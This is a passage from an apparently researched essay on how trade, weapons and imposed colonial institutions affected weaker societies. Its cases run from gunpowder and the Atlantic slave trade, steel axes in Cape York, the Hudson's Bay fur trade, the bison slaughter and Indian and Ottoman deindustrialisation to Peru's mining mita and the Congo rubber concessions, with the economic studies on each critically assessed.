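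Whatley then repeated the test with 17 other goods in place of gunpowder. Wrought iron, a category that probably included guns, had a similar effect, which fits his theory. But so did glass, which is no help in capturing slaves, as well as some textiles and miscellaneous manufactures. Part of the effect may be that a good year for imports of any kind encouraged people to bring more captives to the coast. Whatley says his result survived these tests, but that somewhat overstates how well it held up.

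In another test, Whatley used the ends of Britain's wars, when the army stopped buying powder and manufacturers had more to sell to Africa. Slave exports rose after these increases in powder too, by about 1.8 per cent for every 10 per cent more powder. But peace also made the Atlantic safer for slave ships, so cheap powder may not have been the reason. Whatley's largest estimate, that 1 per cent more powder led to 50 per cent more slaves within about five years, is almost certainly a slip, since his other estimates imply an increase of about 0.5 per cent.

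The evidence for the other half of the cycle, in which slave exports brought in more gunpowder, is stronger. When slave exports rose, shipments of gunpowder kept increasing for two or three more years. Gunpowder and the slave trade clearly grew together, and the records of individual states suggest that fear of armed neighbours was one reason. Whatley's figures make it likely that powder also increased the number of people captured, but they don't show by how much.

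In West Africa, rulers and merchants chose to trade captives for guns, but the people they sold had no choice. The raids that supplied the captives also gave neighbours a new reason to arm. Māori, by contrast, could buy muskets with potatoes and flax, so their arms race could slow down once every tribe had enough guns.

### Steel axes in northern Australia

Some anthropologists argued that even a harmless tool could destroy a society. Lauriston Sharp made the best-known version of this argument in a 1952 article, reprinted as *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1960). In the 1930s he had lived with the Yir Yoront and neighbouring peoples on Cape York Peninsula in Queensland, where missionaries were handing out steel axes.

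Before the missionaries came, only men made and owned stone axes. Women used them constantly, especially for firewood, but had to borrow them from male relatives, and each loan reminded everyone of the men's authority. The stone came from quarries hundreds of miles to the south through a chain of trading partners, who met at large yearly gatherings. The axe was also one clan's totem, linked to it by myths about the clan's ancestors.

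The missionaries gave steel axes to women and young men as well, so older men sometimes had to borrow from people who used to borrow from them. A man who could get an axe at the mission also needed trading partners less. Because no myth explained the steel axe, several clans could claim it. Sharp wrote that the axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He predicted that the Yir Yoront would abandon their beliefs altogether and fall into apathy or sorcery, which would give missionaries a chance to supply a new religion.

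In 1968 the anthropologist John Taylor settled at Edward River to see what had happened. Some Yir Yoront lived at this mission, founded three years after Sharp left, with other peoples Sharp had studied. The missionaries had performed about 270 baptisms by 1967. But Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that church attendance had already collapsed, while adults and children could still recite their main totems without hesitation. Women still had to borrow axes from the men, who owned them.

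The beliefs had survived partly because people kept changing them. In one new myth, God tries to teach the ancestors to read, but they find the letters too hard, so they give back the books and guns and keep their spears. After the missionaries banned the old funerals and insisted on immediate Christian burial, people developed a separate ceremony, held some time after the burial, to make the dead person's house fit to live in again. It combined dances modelled on those of the Torres Strait Islanders with parts of the old initiation dances. But the last initiation ceremony took place in 1946, and rites to increase the supply of wild food lapsed once most food came from a store.

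Taylor thinks Sharp went wrong by overestimating how much the totems covered. Sharp had listed more than 220 for one clan of about 40 people. If all 26 clans had as many, their totems would have covered some 5,000 things, and any new object might have upset the whole scheme. Taylor never found another list nearly as long. He concluded that totems mainly stood for events in myths that supported each clan's claim to its land, and a steel axe did not threaten such claims. People at Edward River assumed that Europeans had stories of their own to explain European goods.

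Taylor's evidence only partly answers Sharp. Many Yir Yoront lived at another mission, and Taylor says little about what became of the old trade in stone. But he found beliefs and customs still present where Sharp had expected them to vanish.

### Alcohol

Taylor also found much misery at Edward River, including widespread alcohol abuse, fights that fairly often ended in killing, and neglect of children and old people. When drink caused trouble, people told one another, "We don't have the story for that thing."

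The common belief that Indigenous peoples have an inborn weakness for alcohol has limited biological support. Native Americans do die of alcohol-related causes at several times the rate of other Americans. A 1971 Canadian study also found that Indigenous volunteers cleared alcohol from their blood more slowly than white volunteers, but later studies mostly failed to confirm this difference. Gene variants that make drinking unpleasant for many East Asians are rare in Native Americans, but they are also rare in Europeans, so they can't explain why Native Americans would suffer more than Europeans.

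Surveys of drinking don't fit the belief well either. James Cunningham and colleagues found in 2016 that Native Americans were about as likely as white Americans to drink heavily and more likely to abstain. In *Drunken Comportment* (1969), Craig MacAndrew and Robert Edgerton collected accounts of peoples who drank peacefully at first and became violent drinkers only later, which suggests that people learn how to behave when drunk. Māori had no alcohol before contact, and many disliked it for decades, calling it *waipiro*, or stinking water.

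Alcohol has done great harm in many Indigenous communities, but the evidence that Indigenous people are biologically more vulnerable to it is poor. It is hard to count all of this harm as unforced, because the damage is often worst among people who had already lost their land or moved into crowded settlements, and poor medical care probably accounts for some of the deaths.

### Why guns did more harm than axes

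The case that freely adopted technology can harm a society is strongest for weapons. A musket, unlike an axe, was most useful to its owner when the neighbours had none, so each purchase made other people less safe and gave them a reason to buy one too. In New Zealand, no outsider had to force anyone to buy a gun, yet deaths in the resulting wars roughly equalled the whole fall in population before 1840.

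Sharp's prediction of cultural collapse was much too strong. The steel axe may have weakened some old men's authority for a time, but people could decide what it meant and fit it into their lives. But a tribe could not protect itself from armed enemies nearby by changing its myths.

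## Does trade with a far more productive party leave the weaker one worse off?

Most of the goods that weaker societies bought from stronger ones, such as cloth, kettles, blankets and tobacco, were less dangerous than muskets. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Being less productive therefore doesn't mean, as people often fear, that a society will have nothing worth selling and be ruined by cheap imports. But Ricardo's argument depends on conditions that often didn't hold when very unequal societies met.

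### Comparative advantage

In this example, villagers and newcomers all need grain and cloth. In a day, a newcomer can grow twice as much grain as a villager or make eight times as much cloth. The table shows each person's daily output and what they have before and after trade.

| | Grain in a full day | Cloth in a full day | Alone, half a day on each | With trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 2 | 1 | 1 grain, ½ cloth | 1 grain, 1 cloth |
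| Newcomer | 4 | 8 | 2 grain, 4 cloth | 2 grain, 6 cloth |

A newcomer who grows one measure of grain forgoes making two pieces of cloth, while a villager forgoes only half a piece. Less cloth is therefore lost when villagers grow the grain, even though they are worse at growing it. Economists say that villagers have a comparative advantage in grain.

In the last column, one newcomer trades with two villagers at a rate of one piece of cloth for one measure of grain. The villagers grow only grain and trade half of it. The newcomer makes eight pieces of cloth and trades two of them for two measures of grain. Nobody works longer than before, but each villager has twice as much cloth and the newcomer has 50% more.

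Any price between half a piece and two pieces of cloth for a measure of grain benefits both sides. A buyer with no rivals can push the price down towards half a piece, leaving the villagers almost none of the gain, while competing buyers will bid it up. The newcomers remain far richer at any of these prices.

The price can't fall below half a piece, because if the newcomers offer less, the villagers can go back to making their own cloth and be no worse off than before. Trade can therefore leave them worse off as a group only if something damages that outside option.

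### How the gains can disappear

The newcomers might want the villagers' land more than their grain. Suppose a newcomer could earn three pieces of cloth a day by keeping sheep on a villager's plot, where the harvest is worth only two. If the villager's ownership is secure, the newcomer has to rent the plot, perhaps for two and a half pieces, and both gain. If it isn't, the newcomer can drive the villager off and keep all three. Ricardo's argument doesn't rule this out, because it compares trade with no trade and leaves out theft.

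The villagers may also lose skills, and after a generation of buying cloth, perhaps nobody can weave. When they could, they would have refused to pay more than two measures of grain for a piece of cloth, since they could make it themselves by giving up that much grain. Once they can't weave, the seller can charge more.

A natural resource can run down in much the same way. In *International Trade and Open-Access Renewable Resources* (1997), the economists Brander and Taylor modelled a small country that exports a resource anyone may harvest, such as fish or furs. When trade begins, people gain at once from the higher price. But the price also attracts more harvesting, the stock shrinks, and if the country still makes other goods, it ends up poorer than it was without trade. In their two-country model in *Open Access Renewable Resources* (1996), the importer gains, and a tariff it imposes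 always helps the exporter. The exporter's loss depends on harvesting being unrestricted.

Even if the village as a whole gains, some villagers can lose. Before trade, a full-time weaver could exchange a piece of cloth for two measures of grain. After trade begins, the same cloth brings only one, so the weaver's income in grain halves, while a farmer's harvest buys twice as much cloth. A weaver with land can switch to farming, but one without land may go hungry.

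### Furs on Hudson Bay

The early fur trade in what is now northern Canada came close to Ricardo's conditions. The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm founded in 1670, bought furs from Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwa hunters at posts around the bay. The economists Carlos and Lewis (2001) point out in *Agents of their Own Desires* that neither side could coerce the other and that land ownership was not at issue. The Company set up separate posts for groups that were old enemies, because war interrupted the supply of furs.

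The Hudson's Bay Company's accounts show that hunters got better terms once they could also sell to the French. The Company priced both furs and goods in beaver skins. In 1730, hunters brought furs listed at 47,656 skins to York Factory, its largest post, and received goods listed at 33,734, or about 71 skins' worth of goods for every 100 skins' worth of furs. French traders then moved into the area, and hunters could sell to whichever side paid better. By the early 1750s they were getting 115 for every 100. Beaver prices in London had more than doubled since the 1710s, so French competition doesn't explain the whole increase.

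In 1740 the hunters spent 44 per cent of their earnings on guns, ammunition and tools, 9 per cent on household goods such as kettles and blankets, and the rest on tobacco, alcohol, cloth and other luxuries. They bought about five small drinks' worth of alcohol per person that year. Carlos and Lewis found that when fur prices rose, Indigenous hunters brought in more furs and spent more on luxuries, whereas earlier historians believed that they wanted a fixed quantity of goods and worked less. This increase is good evidence that the hunters thought the trade worth their time.

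In their 2010 book, *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, Carlos and Lewis also compared the hunters with poor English families. According to Binnema's (2012) review, they found that real incomes were "not very different". The hunters ate much better and wore somewhat better clothes, but had worse housing. Another reviewer, Stephen (2012), objected that the two groups are too different to compare, and that several of the book's other conclusions rest on a series of estimates. The comparison is also weak evidence that trade made the hunters better off. Hunting, gathering and other traditional work still took at least three quarters of their labour, so they would probably have eaten well without the Company.

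Competition improved the hunters' bargaining position, but the higher prices also gave them a reason to use up the beaver they depended on. Fort Albany, another of the Company's posts, received nearly 23,000 beaver pelts a year in 1748 and 1749 but only 3,600 in 1770. Some of the missing furs may have gone to rival traders, but Carlos and Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, calculate that beaver numbers fell around all three posts they studied, and that hunters took too many around the two that faced French competition. Custom protected people from starvation by allowing anyone in need to hunt beaver for food on another group's territory, but this meant that a hunter who spared a beaver could not count on finding it the next year.

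Later the hunters had fewer buyers to choose from. In 1821 the Company merged with its main Canadian rival, and for decades it had little serious competition. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* explains that until the late 19th century the Company also paid hunters in credit at its own posts, not in cash, so they couldn't shop around.

### Japan after 1859

Japan is a better place to measure the gains, because it went from almost no foreign trade to nearly free trade within a few years. In *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, Bernhofen and Brown (2004) checked whether Japan then traded as Ricardo would have predicted. They valued its imports and exports at the prices Japanese buyers had paid before the country opened. In every year they studied, the imports were worth more than the exports at those prices. Japan was selling what it could make relatively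 cheaply and buying what had been relatively expensive at home.

Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used similar data to estimate how much Japan gained. If exports worth 100 at the old prices pay for imports that would once have cost 150, the gain is at most 50. It is probably smaller, since people buy some imports only because they have become cheap. Bernhofen and Brown found that trade could have been worth no more than 8 or 9 per cent of Japan's income in the early 1850s.

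That is a useful gain, but not enough to make a poor country rich. The calculation leaves out the machines and methods that Japan later acquired through trade, and it doesn't show who received the gain. American warships forced Japan to negotiate, and the treaties that followed took away its control over its tariffs until 1911. A weaker party can evidently gain from trade that it was forced to begin, at least if it keeps its land and government, as Japan did.

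### Deerskins and rum in Choctaw country

The Choctaw, who lived mostly in what is now Mississippi, also sold skins to Europeans, with a much worse outcome. For decades they played the French and British off against each other, until France gave up its North American colonies in 1763. In *The Roots of Dependency* (1983), the historian Richard White argues that British traders then used liquor to draw the Choctaw deeper into the deerskin trade. In 1772 several chiefs complained that rum "pours in upon our nation like a great Sea". In White's account, the Choctaw killed too many deer, came to depend on European goods, and were destitute by the time the United States began to force them west in 1830.

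In *Untangling the Roots of Dependency*, Van Hoak thinks White made the Choctaw look too helpless. They adapted to the market, kept some economic independence and tried to stop the liquor trade themselves. Choctaw speakers also customarily belittled themselves in diplomacy, so their speeches are poor evidence that they were destitute. This is a fair point, since anyone asking for gifts has a reason to sound poor.

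However one reads the speeches, the Choctaw fell into debt. Traders sold them goods on credit, and a hunter who could no longer find enough deer couldn't pay. In 1805 the Choctaw ceded more than four million acres to the United States, and most of the purchase money went to a trading firm they owed. Trade had given creditors a claim against the Choctaw that the United States could use to get land. A hunter's debts posed no such danger on Hudson Bay in the 18th century, because the Company had no settlers waiting for the land.

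### The slaughter of the bison

The worst loss happened on the Great Plains, where many nations lived mainly off bison. They ate the meat, made clothes and tents from the hides, and made tools from the bones. Around 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hides into industrial leather. In little more than ten years, hunters killed nearly all of the 10 to 15 million animals that remained.

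*Buffalo Hunt* (M. Scott Taylor, 2011) attributes the speed of the slaughter of the bison to the new tanning method, steady hide prices and the absence of limits on hunting. The supply of bison hides hardly affected their price because cattle hides were a close substitute and had a very large world market. In a purely American market, so many bison hides would have lowered the price, and many hunters would have quit.

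A standard formula for the growth of an animal population shows how many bison hunters could have taken without destroying the herd:

yearly growth = r × X × (1 − X/K)

Here X is the number of animals, K is the number the land can feed, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. Taylor takes 15 million for K and 0.2 for r. Growth is fastest at 7.5 million animals, at 0.2 × 7.5 million × 0.5, or 750,000 a year. Hunters had probably killed fewer than 500,000 a year before 1870. Hunting for export alone killed almost nine million between 1871 and 1883, about 700,000 a year on average. If the earlier hunting continued at close to its old rate, the total kill was far more than the herd could replace.

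In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022) measured how the loss of the bison affected the people who relied on them. They compared bison-reliant nations in the area of the slaughter with nations that had never relied on bison. To estimate the effect on height, they used measurements of about 15,000 Native Americans taken by the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team between about 1890 and 1903. Adjusting for age, they calculated how average height changed between people born before the bison disappeared and people born after, then subtracted the change in the other nations from the change in the bison-reliant nations. For example, if average height had fallen by 0.5 cm in the other nations and by 3 cm in the bison-reliant nations, the estimated effect would be a loss of 2.5 cm.

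People in the bison nations had been about 2.7 centimetres taller than the others, and the generation born after the slaughter is estimated to have lost almost all of that advantage. The real damage was probably greater, because Boas could measure only those who survived. In the early 20th century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations, according to the published version of the study. Their income per person was 25 per cent lower, on average, in the second half of the century, and it still is.

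The income results are less convincing than the height results because nobody recorded incomes before the slaughter. Feir and colleagues could only compare reservations afterwards, and the bison nations differed from the others in many ways. Still, the income gap remained when they accounted for farmland quality, the droughts of the 1930s and the law that had broken up many reservations into private plots. Nations with better access to credit in 1870 later caught up more, apparently because they could move into other work. Most nations had few such choices, because their members generally needed an official's permission to leave a reservation and the government supported little except farming. These restrictions also applied to other nations, so they can't explain the whole gap, but they probably made the loss of the bison much harder to recover from.

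The Plains nations had not sold off their own herds. In treaties of the late 1860s, several had given up land in return for promises that included exclusive hunting rights, but the United States let commercial hunters ignore those rights. Feir and colleagues add that generals encouraged soldiers to kill bison to force the nations to settle on reservations. Taylor thinks the army mattered much less than the hide trade. Either way, American hunters and European tanners made most of the profit from animals that the Plains nations depended on.

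### Cloth in India and the Ottoman Empire

Furs and hides don't compete with anything the seller makes, but cloth does. India was one of the world's major cloth exporters in the early 18th century. By the middle of the 19th, it had lost all of its export market and much of its domestic market, mainly to Britain. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* puts India's share of world industrial output at about 25 per cent in 1750 and 2 per cent in 1900. Part of that fall reflects growth elsewhere. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimates that world output grew about fourfold in those years, so India's share would have dropped to about 6 per cent even if its own output had stayed the same. The further drop to 2 per cent means that India's output shrank.

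Many Indians blame British rule for the collapse of India's textile industry. Others blame machines, which ruined hand workers in Britain too. In *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008) suggest that the decline began before factory cloth arrived. Grain prices rose as the Mughal Empire broke up and droughts became more common. Weavers needed higher wages to buy food, which made Indian cloth more expensive abroad. After about 1810, falling prices for British factory goods were the main cause of the decline.

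The Ottoman Empire, which ruled Turkey and much of the Middle East, helps separate the effects of competition from those of colonial rule, because no European power governed its core in the 19th century. *Ottoman de-industrialization, 1800–1913* (Pamuk and Williamson, 2011) describes a similar decline there. By mid-century the region had lost most of its textile exports and much of its home market. Hand spinners, many of them women, could not match the price of machine-made yarn, though some weavers survived by using it. Everyone who bought cloth paid less, so average incomes could rise even as many textile workers lost their livelihoods.

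Factory competition could therefore destroy much of a country's textile industry even if the country wasn't a colony. But the Ottoman government was not entirely free either. In 1838 it needed British support against its rebellious governor in Egypt, and it signed a treaty that kept import duties low and banned state monopolies. More such treaties followed. Pamuk (1984), in *The Ottoman Empire in the Great Depression of 1873-1896*, finds that Ottoman foreign trade grew by about 5 per cent a year or more for most of the next three decades. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the Ottomans had been able to protect their spinners.

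A teaching text from the University of Delhi, *Trade and Industry*, makes a narrower case against British rule. It accepts that handicrafts declined wherever modern industry developed, but argues that in colonised India new industry did not adequately replace them. That is true for most of the 19th century, although Bombay had cotton mills from the 1850s. The Ottomans also built few factories, so colonial rule can't be the only explanation. Low tariffs can't be the only explanation either, because Japan had them too, and by the late 1890s it was exporting more cotton yarn than it imported.

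### When trade protected the weaker party

Trade protected people most when they had something that the stronger party wanted and couldn't easily take or produce without them. The Hudson's Bay Company needed skilled hunters across an enormous territory and would have lost money by driving them out. Hunters did even better while they had a second buyer. The Choctaw had similar skills, but settlers valued their land more than their deerskins. The Plains nations were skilled at hunting bison, but hide hunters didn't need their help because they could shoot the animals themselves.

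People also had to be able to stop others from exhausting the resources they lived on. The Cree could only partly do this, and the Plains nations could not do it at all once the United States stopped honouring its treaties. In the textile trade, protection depended on whether displaced workers had land or other work to turn to, and average incomes don't show whether they did.

Even good terms lasted only while they suited the stronger party. In 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to sell Canada its claim to most of the region for £300,000. Canada wanted the land for farms and a railway. The Cree, who had supplied the Company with furs for two centuries, had no say in the sale.

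## What harm do imposed institutions do after the conquest is over?

The sale of the Hudson's Bay Company's claim put the Cree under a government they had not chosen. Canada's Indian Act of 1876 gave federal officials wide powers over First Nations. Farmers on prairie reserves soon needed an official's permit to sell their crops, and until 1960 most First Nations people couldn't vote in federal elections unless they gave up their legal status as Indians. There was little fighting apart from a short rebellion in 1885, but without a vote, First Nations people had little chance of changing the permit rule, which made them poorer.

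Other colonial governments did this kind of harm by rewriting land titles, drafting workers, appointing chiefs who answered to officials instead of villagers, and taxing people who had no say in how the money was spent. Economists have tried to measure how much of the damage remains after the rulers left. Conquerors didn't choose territory at random, so the most careful studies compare neighbours on either side of an old border, or use an accident that decided who came under which kind of rule.

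### Land lost by law

The United States took much Indigenous land by war and treaty, and then took more by changing how it was owned. The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the government divide reservations into family plots and sell the remaining land to settlers. Reservation land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. The act still causes trouble because many plots passed undivided to all of an owner's heirs. A field can now have hundreds of owners, and most of them may have to agree before anyone can lease it.

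In 2021 the sociologist Justin Farrell and colleagues used treaties, maps and tribal records to estimate how much land Indigenous nations had lost in the 48 adjoining US states. The loss was 98.9 per cent if an area that several nations used is counted once for each of them, and 93.9 per cent if it is counted only once. About 42 per cent of the nations in the historical records have no officially recognised land today. The others hold, on average, 2.6 per cent of their former area. Their present land also tends to be hotter and drier than their former land, and is less likely to have oil or gas beneath it. The old boundaries are uncertain, but no plausible error would change the overall findings much.

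These figures measure what people lost but not how much poorer the loss made their descendants. Estimating that requires a comparison with similar people who escaped the same treatment.

### Peru's mining draft

From 1573 to 1812, Spanish officials made more than 200 Indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men, in rotation, to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Some of these men travelled 1,000 kilometres each way, for wages too low to live on. The draft, known as the mita, applied only within one continuous region. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compared living standards on the two sides of that region's boundary two centuries later.

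The method is called regression discontinuity. Incomes may change gradually across a region, for example with distance from a city, but they shouldn't jump at a line that has had no legal force since 1812 unless something about the line mattered. Dell's equation is roughly

log of consumption = a + γ × M + f(location) + other factors + chance

M is 1 for districts inside the boundary and 0 for those outside, and f(location) accounts for gradual change across the map, so γ measures the jump at the boundary. In one version, γ was −0.277, which means that households inside consumed about 76 per cent as much as similar households outside (e^(−0.277) ≈ 0.76). Stunting was also about 6 percentage points more common among schoolchildren inside, in a region where 40 per cent of children were stunted. Tax assessments from just before the draft began were nearly the same on both sides, so neither side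 seems to have been poorer at the start.

The height result is stronger than the consumption result because it uses a census of more than 100,000 children, while the consumption survey covered only about 1,000 to 1,500 households. When Dell allowed for gradual change in both latitude and longitude, the estimated gap in consumption was similar but too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

Dell's explanation for the gap gives large landowners a surprisingly useful role. To keep workers available for the mines, Spain discouraged private estates inside the boundary. The estate owners outside it later lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use. Paved roads now reach 40 per cent of the districts outside the boundary and 18 per cent of those inside. After independence, Peru abolished communal landholding inside the boundary but gave farmers no enforceable titles, and aspiring landowners seized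 much of the land. If Dell is right, much of the draft's lasting harm came through what independent Peru did, or failed to do, after the draft ended.

Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The long shadow of history*, deny that the harm lasted. They agree that forced labour badly hurt Indigenous settlements in Peru. Among the 500 they studied, those subject to it lost more people than the others in the first century, but recovered before independence. Later records of literacy, access to land, roads and night-time light show no significant difference between the two groups. Migrants were exempt from the labour draft, so many people moved. Some communities paid silver instead of sending men, and Spaniards without drafted workers offered wages.

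A separate essay, *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025), also disputes Dell's map. Colonial provinces followed groups of people more than fixed territory, so drafted and exempt settlements were mixed together, and Dell's boundary puts some of them on the wrong side. This is a serious objection, but random mistakes of that kind usually make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

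Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, found that between 2001 and 2019 households inside Dell's line kept earning and spending roughly 30 per cent less than those outside, even as the whole region grew richer. They used the same line as Dell, so their study can't show that the mita caused the gap. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found 47 per cent fewer surnames in the districts inside the line, which they attribute to past migration. If the people who left were healthier or more skilled than those who stayed, their departure would explain some of the gap.

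Whatever caused the income gap, Agüero and Campanario estimate that ordinary welfare payments reduced it from 34 per cent to 29 per cent. Peru designed these payments for poor families and pensioners throughout the country, not to make up for the mita.

### Rubber concessions in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as a personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 his government gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in parts of the north. Each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks as a tax, which in one district took ten days out of every fourteen. Armed sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed people who fell short, and families went hungry because the men had no time to farm. The companies left in 1906, when the wild rubber was nearly exhausted.

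Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, applied Dell's method to the borders of the two concessions. Officials had drawn these borders around river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the officials had little chance to pick out richer or poorer villages. People just inside the old borders now have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in an area where the average is five. They score about a quarter lower on an index of household possessions, and women and children are shorter for their age. A river basin might differ from its surroundings for natural reasons, so Lowes and Montero repeated the test on the country's other large basins, where the differences were mostly smaller.

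The concessions lasted only 14 years, but they still matter a century later. Lowes and Montero think this is mainly because the companies changed who governed the villages. Company men jailed or killed chiefs who resisted and replaced them with people who would enforce the quotas. The researchers interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the border of one concession, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs inside the old concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than those outside it, and they did less to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes.

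Villages outside the concessions probably began to elect their chiefs after the companies came, while many of those inside kept the families the companies had favoured. The limited records suggest that nearly all chiefs in both areas had inherited their positions before the companies came, so the companies probably didn't abolish elections.

People with roots inside the concessions were also more trusting and more willing to share money. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers learned to rely on one another because their chiefs had failed them, and that this helped bad chiefs stay in office. The first claim is plausible, but the second is mostly conjecture, since the survey can't show that trust kept anyone in power.

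The study also can't separate the effect of imposed chiefs from that of terror and hunger, because the same villages suffered all of them. The villages outside the companies' territory belonged to the same colony and later came under Belgian rule too, so the estimates measure only the extra harm that the companies did.

Forced labour didn't always leave a district poorer than its neighbours. In the 19th century the Dutch made villagers on Java grow sugar, and Dell and Benjamin Olken found that the areas around the old sugar factories are now richer and more industrial than similar places nearby. Unlike wild rubber, which needed almost nothing but labour, sugar needed factories and transport. The later gains did little for the villagers who had been forced to grow it.

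### Direct and indirect rule in India

Britain was the dominant military power throughout India after the 1850s but governed only part of it directly. In 1910 it recognised about 680 native states, which covered 45 per cent of the subcontinent's area and had 23 per cent of its people. Britain controlled their defence and foreign policy, while Indian rulers largely ran everything else, including public works. India is therefore a good place to study the effect of direct foreign rule separately from the effect of the capability gap, which was much the same everywhere.

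A simple comparison of direct and indirect rule would be misleading because the British had annexed the better farmland. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010) avoids this problem by using a policy of the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, who from 1848 to 1856 annexed states whose ruler died without a natural heir. Whether a ruler left an heir had little to do with soil quality, so it worked somewhat like a lottery, which economists call an instrument. Suppose that a death without an heir made direct rule 80 percentage points more likely and reduced the share of villages with a road by 16 points. Direct rule would then have reduced the share by 16 ÷ 0.8, or 20 points.

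Iyer found that districts once under direct rule had fewer schools, health centres and roads decades after independence. *The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) added data from the 2001 and 2011 censuses. The table gives its estimates, in percentage points, of how direct rule changed the share of villages with each facility.

| Facility | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
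| Middle school | −8.7 | −8.8 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
| Primary health centre | −2.4 | −3.9 | −0.7 | −3.2 |
| Health subcentre | −4.1 | −6.3 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Road | −18.9 | −20.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

The gaps in 1981 and 1991 are unlikely to be due to chance, but the later ones could be. Iyer and Weir conclude that the gaps had closed by 2001, though 2011 looks like a safer date for middle schools and roads. They attribute the closing to national programmes that aimed to give every village access to the same basic services. The estimates are less secure than they look because they depend heavily on only 20 districts where a ruler had died without an heir, 16 of which Britain annexed.

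British land taxes seem to have had a longer-lasting effect. In some districts, officials made landlords responsible for the tax and let them collect what they could from the farmers. In others, the farmers or their villages paid the government directly. Iyer and Weir found that from 1988 to 2011 crop yields were still about 20 per cent higher where landlords had not been responsible for the tax. Landlord districts had been more productive under the British and fell behind only in the late 1960s, when new kinds of seed arrived and their farmers were slower to adopt them. The harm may therefore not have appeared until farmers had new technology to adopt. But when Iyer and Weir used an instrument for the choice of tax system, only the later gap in wheat yields was clear, so the 20 per cent may partly reflect other differences between the districts.

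### The colonial-origins debate

Comparisons within one country miss any harm that reached both sides of an internal boundary. Abad and Maurer concede that their own work has this limitation, which they compare to the possibility that slavery in South Carolina changed laws and customs in New York. Comparing whole countries can detect such effects, but countries differ in many more ways than neighbouring villages do.

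In the best-known study of this question, published in 2001, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and set up courts and property rights for themselves. Where fevers killed them, they sent few settlers and built governments to extract wealth. In the economists' account, these institutions outlasted independence and explain much of why some former colonies are rich and others poor. They used the death rates of early Europeans in 64 former colonies as a statistical instrument for institutions. They found that countries where Europeans had died at higher rates now protected property less well and had lower incomes.

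Albouy (2012), in a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, disputed the death rates the paper used. For 36 of the 64 countries, the rate came from another country, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also mixed labourers, bishops and soldiers, some of them on campaign, when troops died much faster than in barracks. Albouy thought this mixture favoured the paper's theory. Once he corrected for these problems, the link between death rates and property rights became unreliable, and the estimated effect of property rights on income often had an infinite margin of error. The margin can be infinite because the method divides by the strength of that link, which might be zero.

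Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* that Albouy wanted to discard almost 60 per cent of the sample, including all of Latin America, although plenty of information about European deaths there survives. In the published version, they added that their results became stronger when they limited the influence of extreme death rates, and held even under harsh versions of Albouy's criticism.

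The reply supports the link between death rates and institutions better than the link between institutions and income. Malaria still makes people ill and poor in many of the places where it once killed Europeans. Settlers also brought schooling, as Edward Glaeser and colleagues pointed out in 2004, and education may have mattered more than courts. There are other reasons to believe that extractive government harms growth, but the death rates of soldiers and bishops can't be used to measure how much.

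Treating the settler colonies as success stories is also morally odd. Courts in the United States and Australia protected the settlers' property, much of which had belonged to Indigenous people. High average incomes there mostly measure how the settlers' descendants are doing.

### Islands colonised for longer

Feyrer and Sacerdote (2009), in *Colonialism and Modern Income*, studied about 80 small islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans and found that those that spent longer as European colonies are richer today. They used wind patterns as an instrument for how long each island had been a colony, since sailing ships depended on the wind. Each extra century of colonial rule was associated with roughly 40 per cent higher income. Colonial rule seems to have helped more after 1700 than before, and more under the United States, Britain, France or the Netherlands than under Spain or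 Portugal.

This is evidence against the idea that foreign rule always makes a place poorer. But every island in the study was once a colony, so the study compares longer with shorter colonial rule. It can't show how an island would have done if Europeans had traded with it but never governed it. The winds that brought governors also brought merchants, so it is hard to separate the benefits of rule from those of trade. Some of the richer islands still belong to wealthy countries that support their budgets.

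More seriously, average income counts only the people alive now. Imagine an island where 1,000 people each produce goods worth 100 a year. Colonists arrive, 900 islanders die, and 1,900 newcomers move in. If everyone later produces 150, income per person has risen by half despite the deaths. The average would be the same if the 100 surviving islanders still earned 100 each and the newcomers earned slightly more than 150. Much of the Caribbean has a similar history. Most people there now descend from enslaved Africans or from labourers who came from India, and very few descend mainly from the people who lived there in 1492. The question of whether colonial rule raised incomes hardly applies to those earlier inhabitants.

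### Self-government in British Columbia

If rule by outsiders does harm in itself, communities should do better when they run more of their own affairs, even if the society around them remains just as powerful. In 1998 the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde looked for this difference among nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia. They counted youth suicides from 1987 to 1992. More than half the communities had none, while some had rates many times the national average.

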